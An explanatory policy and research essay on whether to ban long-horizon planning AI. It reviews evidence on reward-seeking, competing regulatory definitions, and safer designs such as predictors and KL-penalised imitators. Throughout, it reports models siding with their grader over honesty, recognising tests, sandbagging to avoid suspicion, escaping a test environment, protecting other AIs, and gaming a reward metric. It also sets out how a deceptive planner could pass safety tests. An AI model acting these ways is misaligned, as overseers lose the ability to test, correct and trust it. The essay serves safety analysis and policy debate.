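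In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's rate before it had seen any documents was close to 87%, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

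The comparison with the early version is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made that version break promises much less often than usual. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made it more honest in general. The broader pattern also appeared in tests that didn't involve promises. They taught the models invented preferences about harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured the effect on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. The difference was much smaller, if there was one, when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

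These results are strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only builds habits, but they come from programming tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result.

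The experiments also provide little evidence about horizons. A model can break a promise to finish a programming task without planning beyond it. Højmark and colleagues show that some models care about the grader, which Cohen's argument needs, but they didn't compare models with short and long horizons. The claim that a long horizon makes such a model much more dangerous still rests on the kind of arithmetic set out above.

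### Starting from human imitation

Language models learn to imitate human writing before they receive any reward. This weakens the assumption that an agent has no strong bias towards the intended explanation. A model trained on millions of pages about what people want is unlikely to infer that its developers built a camera because they love the number 1. Cohen said in the interview that nobody had a clear way to turn an instruction such as "make the world better" into a program for choosing actions. Language models now routinely act on written instructions, so this is less of an obstacle than it was.

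However, a model that understands an instruction may still not follow it when something else earns the reward. The late version of o3 sometimes noted this conflict in its written reasoning, then chose what the grader would reward.

Imitation is also becoming a smaller part of training. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots weak reinforcement learners because most of their ability came from imitation. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning now on balance uses more compute than pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. His example is Reflection AI's model Beam, which spent less than four weeks in pre-training on 6,144 chips and then four weeks in reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type. Reinforcement learning therefore used at least 1.7 times as much chip time, although much of that went to generating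 the model's attempts rather than updating its weights.

The developers of Beam studied how much of a model's behaviour survives this stage. They report in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that behaviour before reinforcement learning does predict behaviour relevant to safety afterwards, but that its frequency can change dramatically. They describe the change with an equation from the study of evolution:

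dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π × (1 − π).

Here π is the share of attempts in which the behaviour appears, and L is its log-odds, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). The behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives is g, measured in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the speed of learning under the training recipe. The log-odds of a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts grow about 25 times more slowly than those of one that appears in half of them, and a behaviour that never appears cannot grow at all. A model that starts as a good imitation of decent people may therefore take a long time to pick up a bad habit, but the habit will spread if it sometimes appears and earns more reward.

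This way of forecasting works fairly well. The developers fitted the constant on a single run, and their predictions of how much each component of the reward would rise correlated at 0.79 with the actual changes across 318 runs. Using measurements taken before reinforcement learning, they could also predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. If regulators could rely on such forecasts, they would have a better option than banning the whole class. But the forecasts work for behaviour that developers can already detect and count. If a takeover attempt becomes worthwhile only once the system is much more capable, developers would have no earlier attempts to count.

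### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers now train models in many different environments, and Lambert puts the number at about a million. If a developer spread 100 million attempts evenly over a million environments, a trick that works in only one would have about 100 chances to be reinforced. A habit of working out and doing what the grader wants could work in every environment, and so have 100 million chances. That makes the habit more useful than the trick, even if it is much rarer at the start.

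In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for separating the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can prevail after training even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold fall in the starting probability takes roughly the same multiple of extra variety to offset.

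If this is right, a common remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson could make reward-seeking more likely. Developers usually add more varied examples until the wrong lesson stops working. That fixes cases like the game-playing agent that ran to the right, but reward-seeking works in all the new examples too. This would also explain why o3 sided with its grader more as training went on, although the framework doesn't prove that this was the cause.

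A system trained this way might also come to seek things other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that training could favour because they lead to behaviour that training reinforces. It also calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise, partly because developers have techniques that let a well-meaning model score almost as highly. That fairly describes the evidence on premise 1. Training can produce a model that puts its grader ahead of its developers, and there are reasons to expect this more often as training grows, but nobody has shown that it must happen.

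### Training for good goals

Another answer to Cohen is that developers can use reinforcement learning to give a system goals that people would be happy for it to pursue. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tried this at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise standard training. The resulting model did better than a comparison model with the same starting point and the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, cheating for reward and harmful advice.

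Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone improved the model's behaviour in other fields. Prompts to play a harmful character also affected it less than they affected the comparison model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training material was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

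These results are encouraging and count against any claim that reinforcement learning pushes models only towards bad behaviour, but they do less to answer Cohen. A model that cares about its grader would also learn to give honest, helpful answers if the grader rewarded them, and would do well on benchmarks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that safety training may correct a model's bad behaviour by changing only its beliefs about what earns reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not use the method of contrasting beliefs, so their results cannot show whether training changed what the model cares about or only those beliefs.

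In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that developers first get an AI to follow instructions where it cannot do serious harm, then make sure it also follows them on "dangerous inputs", his term for situations in which it could successfully go rogue. He thinks that careful study of how AI systems generalise could give developers good grounds for confidence that it will. Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone has such grounds now. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a ban makes more sense if dangerous planners are likely to be built before researchers understand generalisation well enough.

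### Tests that are dangerous or uninformative

Premise 2 is that tests cannot show that a capable planner is safe. Cohen and colleagues ask how testers could find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it a chance to do so. A test that includes a real opportunity is dangerous because the system may take it. If the opportunity is fake and the system can tell, it has every reason to behave, so the test is uninformative. In their comparison, a ruler who fears a coup wants to appoint a general, but a clever general will pass any loyalty test that is safe to set.

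This could happen even if the railway-planning system or the reward-maximiser were not hostile from the start. Suppose that an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps has a 0.7 chance of seizing its reward today but expects the chance to reach 0.95 after 100 steps. With the earlier figures, seizing now is worth 693, obeying throughout is worth 800, and obeying for 100 steps and then seizing is worth 925.5. During those 100 steps the agent behaves like a loyal one, so an examiner who tests it then will find nothing wrong. An agent could also pass tests without recognising them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that it could behave harmlessly until a set date by which its developers will have put it to use.

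A failed test is informative, and a regulator should certainly act on one, but a pass can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a system would try to seize control, and that a safe system always passes. A pass lowers that 20% to about 11% if a dangerous system fails the test half the time, but only to about 19% if a dangerous system recognizes the test and behaves well 95% of the time. Repeating the test helps very little when the system can recognize every test by the same clues.

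Current models sometimes recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model notices that its examiners have put the grader in conflict with the user, decides that this is a test, and picks the option it thinks the examiners want to see. They chose the examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They also cite other work in which a monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also reported that a version of Claude Mythos improperly obtained the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution than it could have because a perfect score might look suspicious.

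Safety training may work less well on models with this awareness. An earlier study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that its training against bad behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

All these findings come from tests, though, which counts against a sweeping version of premise 2. Examiners caught the models because the models wrote down their reasoning or because researchers could read some of their internal activity. Cohen's claim concerns systems that plan much better than people, and he predicted that such methods would work until a system could see through them. Testing weaker systems can't refute that prediction. The evidence does make it more plausible than it was in 2023, because the awareness he worried about has already appeared in models that are far from all-powerful.

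Testing has also proved dangerous in practice. An OpenAI system broke out of a testing environment and reached Hugging Face's computers in July 2026.

The method of contrasting beliefs may partly avoid both dangers. Researchers change what the model believes through training, so they don't have to give it a suspicious prompt or a real opportunity to do harm. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case in their models' responses of a model doubting the invented beliefs. On some tasks, however, the models seldom recalled the beliefs at all, and the researchers could not rule out that some feature of the documents had favoured one side. The method also measures only how much a model's behaviour depends on its grader, not whether the model would seize control if it could. To test that, researchers would have to convince a model that it could get away with it, and a system that plans better than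 they do would be the hardest to convince.

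## Where to draw the line: rival definitions and hard cases

If no test can show that a capable planner is safe, a ban depends on how it defines the systems it covers. Under premise 3, a regulator must be able to apply that definition by looking at how developers built the system. Cohen and colleagues drew the line at long-term planning agents. Other researchers fear much the same systems but would draw it elsewhere. Any definition can cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones, and fixing one fault often makes the other worse.

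### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, offers one alternative. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. AGI normally stands for artificial general intelligence, but Aguirre prefers "autonomous general intelligence", which he describes as the overlap of three properties. Autonomy is the ability to pursue a task without a person directing each step, generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. A system is in the dangerous region only if it is high on all three.

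Some systems already have two of the properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but can only drive, while a chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and skilled but acts only when prompted. Aguirre thinks tools like these could provide most of what people want from AI. He would regulate them in tiers, with stricter requirements for systems that are high on two properties than for those that are high on only one. He would also cap the computation used to train any model at 10^27 operations.

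Requiring all three properties keeps the class small, but it may exclude systems that are more dangerous than some it includes. If a regulator scored each property from 0 to 10 and required at least 7 on all three, a system with scores of 9, 9 and 6 would be outside the class, although it is probably more dangerous than one that scored 7 on everything. A developer could also keep a system outside the class by limiting whichever property is easiest to restore later, most obviously autonomy, which scaffolding can supply.

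Aguirre's definition leaves out the system's goal and time horizon, so it can cover systems that Cohen would allow. An AI that faithfully imitates a versatile, hard-working person and runs an office alone would rate high on all three of Aguirre's properties, but Cohen would expect it to be about as likely to take over the world as the person it imitates.

### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure agency directly in systems built on large language models (LLMs). They argue that most tests of AI agents mix up agency and intelligence. A test that counts completed tasks, for example, gives credit for cleverness and doggedness alike. They separate agency into three dimensions that recur in philosophy, law, biology and computer science:

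- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to another, whatever the task requires.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a person.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

They present the list as a starting point and do not claim that it is complete.

The measurements would come from inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read some property off that list. An earlier project by Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find out what a chatbot had inferred about a user's age, gender, education and social status, and then to alter it. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on scenarios of several steps that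 bring out each dimension of agency. The system would then shift its own internal numbers:

h ← h + α × v.

Here h is the list of numbers at a given layer, v is the direction the probe associates with a dimension such as goal persistence, and α is the size of the shift. A controller would adjust α until a separate probe gave the desired reading on a scale from −1 to 1. This would let the operator adjust each dimension separately.

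With such a scale, regulators could require tests before deployment, set limits for particular industries, and fix a hard ceiling above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, for reliability. Suppose such a system scored −0.8 for rigidity, −0.8 for independence and 0.9 for persistence. Its average would be about −0.2, below a ceiling of 0.5, but its persistence score would exceed that ceiling if it applied to each dimension separately. Boddy and Joseph give no rule for combining the scores, so this system could be legal or illegal depending on which method is used.

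Nobody has yet shown that the sliders work. Boddy and Joseph describe them as a hypothesis that needs testing across different agents and fields. They hope, reasonably, that reading internal activity will be harder to fool than watching outputs, but a ceiling on agency would depend entirely on the kind of inspection that Cohen did not trust. Anyone who holds the model's weights could also push a slider back up, so the ceiling would govern how a company sets its model but not how others could change it. Because the scale deliberately excludes intelligence, a stubborn, incompetent agent could also score as high as a brilliant one.

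### Counting actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees with Cohen and colleagues that advanced long-term planners should not exist, but doubts that training compute can identify them, because much of an agent's ability to reason comes from computation while it runs. Limiting that computation would not work well either, because many people can run the same agent at once, one run can save its results for another, and an agent that keeps learning can learn to do in one quick step what used to take a long chain of reasoning.

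Actions are easier to observe. Designers usually decide what an agent can do, so they can leave out anything inherently dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action, like searching the web or writing a document, is acceptable by itself in normal circumstances, but a clever series of them can create a situation in which the next one is disastrous. Engineers normally guard against this by marking certain states of the world as unsafe. Because nobody can observe the whole state of the world, or list the states that lead to a global catastrophe, Osogami would judge the sequence of actions alone.

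Osogami intends the method to slow things down. The simplest version raises the limit one action at a time. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, the regulator treats sequences of T actions as low-risk and allows them. After enough experience with T actions, the limit can rise to T + 1. If each increase required a month of evidence, an agent allowed 10 actions today would need more than 82 years to reach 1,000. If the limit instead rose by 10% every month, the agent would need about four years.

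A good record under one limit on an agent's actions is weaker evidence than it appears that a higher limit is safe. With only 10 possible actions, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 actions. People will only ever see a tiny share of them, and a good planner may search for an unusual one that nobody has tried. The agent in the earlier example needs 10 steps to seize its reward. It would behave perfectly under a limit of nine actions, which would give the regulator a reason to allow a tenth.

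The count also depends on what an action is. Osogami would ignore the words a model writes to itself and count only actions with tangible effects, such as a call to another program or a message to a person. But one such action could run a program that the agent has just written, and that program could send 10,000 messages. Under the proposal, an agent is not ready for use if nobody can vouch for its individual actions. A coding agent that is allowed to run whatever it writes would probably fail that standard, regardless of how many actions it takes.

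Saved results can undermine this limit, as they can limits on computation. An agent that leaves notes for its next run can carry out a long plan over many short sequences, each within the limit. Osogami calls the proposal a baseline for further research and lists two open questions: which actions to count and how to ensure that an agent halts at its limit.

### Superintelligence in a statement and a bill

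A ban can also be defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it works. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it described as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted these conditions in a draft bill on data centres.

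This is a very high bar. A system that beat every living person at chemistry, programming and persuasion, but was mediocre at a fair number of other things, would arguably fall below it. The statement was a public appeal rather than a draft law, so it did not need to settle such cases.

Lawmakers have to settle these questions of definition. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It goes much further than the three frontier AI bills described earlier. According to their summary, the Act would cover any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment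 of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill itself seems to set a higher bar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that under its text a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise uses "exceeds" rather than "matches".

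Whether a model must match or exceed humans matters less than which humans it is compared with. On a list of 100 domains, a model might beat the average adult in 80 and the best expert in 15. It would be superintelligent under the bill if compared with the average adult, but would fall far short if compared with experts. The law would also need an agreed list of domains, since a model would score higher on a list that divided mathematics into ten domains and manual trades into one. According to Cappelletti, some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, so engineers would want to know whether a model would count as superintelligent before they started work on it.

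The part about disempowering humanity comes closest to what Cohen fears, and his objection to testing applies to it. Prosecutors could rely on indirect evidence, but they would be arguing about a capability nobody had seen in use.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules, and companies building such systems would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Almost any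 chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one in a story or a game, so unless the department defined deception narrowly, this ban would cover systems far less capable than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

### Six hard cases

The definitions give different answers when applied to the same systems:

- a chess engine that searches many moves ahead and beats every human player;
- a recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning to keep people returning to a video site over several months;
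- a power-grid controller that plans a day ahead with a learned model of demand and sends a command every four seconds;
- a chatbot adjusted by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of single answers;
- a coding agent that completes, alone, what would be a day's work for a person;
- a team of agents that each do a short task and pass on the result, and together run a project for months.

A rule aimed at loss of control should probably leave out the chess engine, the recommender, the grid controller and the chatbot, and should cover the coding agent and the team once they are capable enough. Leaving out the recommender is the most doubtful of these judgements. Google researchers reported in 2018 that they had tested this kind of training on live YouTube traffic, and Stuart Russell has long warned that such a system can do better by changing people's tastes than by serving them. That is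 a serious harm, but a use-based rule could deal with it, and a system that can only choose the next video has few ways to stop people from switching it off.

In the table, "in" means that the definition covers the system, and "too much" or "too little" marks a failure.

| Definition | Chess engine | Recommender | Grid controller | Chatbot | Coding agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
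| *Sensible answer* | Out | Out | Out | Out | In if very capable | In if very capable |
| Capable long-term planning agent | Out, but only on capability | Out, but only on capability | Out, but only on capability | Out | In if very capable | Out if judged singly: too little |
| High autonomy, generality and intelligence | Out | Out | Out | Out | In, unless it counts as narrow: too little | Out if judged singly: too little |
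| Ceiling on measured agency | Not a language model, so out | Not a language model, so out | In if built on a language model and one high score is enough: too much | Out | In even if weak: too much | Out if judged singly: too little |
| Limit on action sequences | Out if moves on a board do not count | In: too much | In: too much | Out | In even if weak: too much | In, unless the agents cooperate by chance |
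| Superintelligence, 2025 statement | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out until it beats everyone at nearly everything: too little | Out until it beats everyone at nearly everything: too little |
| Superintelligence, 2026 bill: permanent ban | Out | Out | Out | Depends on the human standard | Depends on the human standard | Depends on the human standard |
| 2026 bill: pause at 10^25 operations | Out | Out at ordinary scale | Out at ordinary scale | In if large: too much | In if large | In if the shared model is large |

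A chess engine is literally a long-term planner, since it compares moves by how well they help it win. Cohen and colleagues' condition that the planner use a learned model of the world excludes most chess engines, but not MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned a model of chess without being given the rules. MuZero falls outside their proposal only because it is not dangerously capable.

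Aguirre's requirement of generality correctly classifies this case much more directly, as well as the recommender and the grid controller. But a planner that knew only about computer networks would count as narrow, even though it might still copy itself to machines beyond its owner's reach.

A single limit on actions works badly for automatic control. The grid controller issues a command every four seconds, so stopping it every 20 actions for human approval would interrupt it every 80 seconds. Osogami would avoid this by setting a separate limit for each type of agent, based on the developer's evidence that shorter sequences had been safe. Grid operators have long experience of automatic control and could probably justify a high limit. But the regulator would then be licensing systems one by one, based on their past behaviour.

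Every definition except the pause in the Sanders bill leaves out present-day chatbots. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. A chatbot trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could indeed continue, but a larger one would be subject to the pause even if its developers had trained it only to imitate human text. A superintelligence ban could eventually cover a model trained purely to predict as well. If such a model came to answer every question better than any expert, it would fit the 2025 statement's description, although Cohen would allow it.

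Whether the coding agent counts as general depends largely on whether the regulator looks at the product or the underlying model. The product may look narrow because it only writes software, but the same weights can usually draft a contract or plan a marketing campaign. Aguirre's definition covers the agent if the regulator judges generality by the weights, but may miss it if the regulator judges by the product. A design-based rule is easier to apply here because the training record is about the weights, which the developer trained.

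Teams of agents are the hardest case. If 200 agents take five actions each, every agent complies with a limit of 10 actions, but together they take 1,000. Among these proposals, only Osogami's works out a remedy. The regulator would treat all the agents' actions as a single graph, with links wherever one agent's result feeds into another's work, and would limit the size of the graph. A central controller could count the actions, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

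The other definitions could adopt this remedy by treating agents that work towards a shared goal as one system. A regulator would then have to decide where a team ends. If every employee of a large company uses an agent, and the agents exchange documents, they all serve the company's goals in some sense, but few people would call them a single planner. A more promising sign of a single planner is a program or agent that assigns the tasks and chooses among plans for the whole project. That coordinator is a long-term planner even if none of the agents it directs is. A rule based only on training would still miss it if its developers had trained it on short tasks and left the long-term planning to the surrounding software.

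None of the definitions gets all six cases right. The planning horizon separates the chatbot from the coding agent, for the reason Cohen gives, but excluding chess engines and grid controllers requires a capability threshold. Neither test covers teams of agents unless the regulator also looks at how the agents work together. So a definition can settle the easy cases, but it would be much longer than the phrase Cohen gave the committee.

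### Products already on sale

In 2023, Cohen was describing future systems. Developers now train their leading models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and these models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of them may already belong to the class Cohen described.

The standard measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Thomas Kwa and colleagues, 2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about an hour, and found that the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by November 2026. At the faster pace found in the most recent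 models, a doubling about every four months, it would reach about 38 hours by the same date, close to a working week.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, leaving few hard enough to measure its limit. A legal limit stated in hours would have the same problem unless somebody kept writing longer tasks and paying people to complete them for comparison.

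Task length also differs from the horizon in Cohen's argument. A clerk can spend all day processing a thousand forms without thinking beyond the next one, while an adviser can choose a single sentence for its effect ten years later. METR measures task length by the hours a human would need, and a model may need only a fraction of that time. Success on one long task also doesn't imply success on a much longer one. If a model completes a day-long task half the time, and failures are independent, it will complete ten such tasks in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

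With those cautions, the leading coding agents are probably long-term planning agents by design. Their developers reward them for results that come only after hundreds of steps, and the agents draw up, compare and revise plans. Turner's objection that training may only have built useful habits applies here too. But a regulator who accepted it would have to look inside the network to apply the rule, which Cohen wanted to avoid. The phrase "long horizon" leaves more room for doubt, because a day is long for a programming task but very short for a plan to take power.

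It is harder to settle whether these agents are also dangerously capable. Osogami points out that Cohen and colleagues do not specify how many resources are enough, and that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. The industry has already passed the Sanders bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. Osogami estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 operations.

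Under Aguirre's definition, the best coding agents are at least close to the line, since they are skilled, run on general-purpose models and work alone for long stretches. Nobody can say where they stand under a ceiling on agency, because there are no validated scores for it. Osogami would prohibit sequences of "thousands or millions of optimized actions" unless there was enough experience to support them. An agent that makes one tool call every 30 seconds takes 960 actions in eight hours, so it would reach the thousands within a few days of continuous work.

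Today's models do not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the 2025 statement does not cover them. It is less clear whether the Sanders bill does. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, a term generally used for AI that equals human reasoning. By that description, Astra would come close to being illegal under the "match or exceed" wording in the sponsors' summary. Under the wording of the bill itself, Brockman could argue that a model that only equals people is not covered.

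A legislature that adopted Cohen's definition today, with a capability threshold at the level of current models, would therefore take products away from paying customers. It could avoid this by setting the threshold just above the best systems on sale, but it would then be assuming that slightly stronger systems are safe because current ones have not caused a catastrophe. This is Osogami's step from T − 1 to T applied to a whole industry. Osogami at least asks for evidence of very low risk before each step, and the escape from OpenAI's testing environment in July 2026 makes that evidence hard to provide.

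## The safer algorithms that would stay allowed

A ban that took today's best coding agents off the market would push developers towards other designs. Cohen's examples of such designs in 2023 were systems that only predict and systems that imitate people. Researchers have since worked out two more in some detail: MONA, a form of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, and Scientist AI, a general-purpose predictor under development by a group around Yoshua Bengio. Each lacks something that a dangerous planner needs, and a regulator would have to know how easily somebody could add it.

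### Predictors and narrow tools

A predictor learns from examples with known answers. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure of error is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. If a scan shows a real tumour, a system that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the system's weights to lower the average loss. The loss doesn't depend on what the doctor decides next, so training doesn't reward the system for influencing the doctor.

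This fails if developers score forecasts against events that the forecasts can affect. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and throws the game. A published forecast can also make itself come true without any sabotage. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster so completely that a bank fails with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. Forecasts of 2% and 99% would then both be accurate, but the 99% forecast would have a lower average log loss (about 0.056, compared with 0.098) because its outcome is more certain. A system trained on how its own published forecasts turned out would therefore score better by predicting the collapse, and so causing it.

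Developers can avoid this by training only on a fixed stock of past data. As a further precaution, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest asking what would happen in a world where the predictor doesn't exist or has no effect. An election forecast made on that assumption doesn't account for its own influence, although voters who read it may still change their minds.

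Bengio and colleagues also describe cruder ways to make AI safer, such as confining its knowledge to one field or giving it very few possible actions. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins contains no information about passwords or people, so no prompt can extract any. The drug-discovery system that found 40,000 possible poisons showed that a narrow model can still do harm within its field. A general chatbot instructed to talk only about proteins is not narrow in this sense because, like the algebra tutor, it still has its broader knowledge.

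### Imitating people

To build an imitator, developers record what people did in many situations and train a network to give high probability to the same actions. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that such a system would be no more likely to take over the world than the person it imitates. His reasoning was that the system picks an action because the person would probably take it, so the action's results affect the choice only to the extent that they mattered to the person.

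An imitator would be in a different position from the person it imitates, because software can run quickly and in thousands of copies that share what they learn. Bengio and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper that superhuman abilities combined with "even ordinary human self-preservation instincts" could be a serious danger. Few would blame a person for fighting to stay alive, but the ban is meant to prevent AI that fights to stay switched on. Cohen co-wrote the paper, so he has endorsed a more cautious view of imitation than the one he gave Parliament.

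The safety case also depends on whom the system imitates. A system that imitated a few hundred carefully chosen office workers would have only their faults. A language model also learns from novelists, fraudsters and propagandists, and from stories about murderous robots. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain cases of "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect another AI even though this doesn't help with its user's task.

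Even an AI that imitates trustworthy people has to guess what they would do in situations none of them has faced. A poor guess may be no worse than a clumsy mistake by itself, but it becomes more serious when developers add reinforcement learning, because the system can then search for the guesses that earn the most reward.

### Adding rewards to an imitator

When developers add rewards to a language model that imitates text, they commonly penalise it for drifting too far from the imitator. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

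KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a)/β(a)],

where π(a) is the new model's probability of behaviour a, β(a) is the imitator's, and the sum covers all possible behaviours. If the new model always does something that the imitator would do once in 22,000 attempts, the divergence is ln 22,000, or about 10 (the unit is the nat). If the imitator would never do it, the divergence is infinite. The penalty looks like a way to let a system pursue rewards while forbidding anything that a decent person wouldn't do.

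*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a gap in this safeguard. The penalty measures the reward-trained model's distance from the imitator, which only approximates the person. Suppose the person would never send a threatening email, but the imitator has seen too few examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. Although the imitation is excellent, the reward-trained model can send the threat every time and incur a penalty of only 10, while the penalty measured against the person would be infinite.

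Their theorem shows that a much better imitator would have the same problem. The theorem covers an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour, and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that fits the record well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the record equally well, because the event isn't in it. The second program needs only a little extra code to recognise the event and search for high reward. If that code took 20 bits, the imitator would give the second program at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. A reward-trained system could then wait for the event and behave like the second program from then on, for a one-off penalty of no more than about 14 nats.

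More data does little to fix this, because new things keep happening and some of them are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the simplest of the new events still to come gets more complex extremely slowly, so the penalty budget that developers can safely allow barely rises. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

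One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. In a written conversation, plain Mixtral played a student, and a version trained with rewards played the teacher. Another program scored the cheerfulness of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher could drift from plain Mixtral by a total of up to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

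When the teacher was allowed to diverge from plain Mixtral by a total of 20 nats, it learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Empty replies were also so short that more of them, and so more rewards, fitted into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, plain Mixtral would also have predicted more silence, because nobody in the conversation was speaking, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher with a 10-nat limit did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time and to the 10-nat one 85% of the time.

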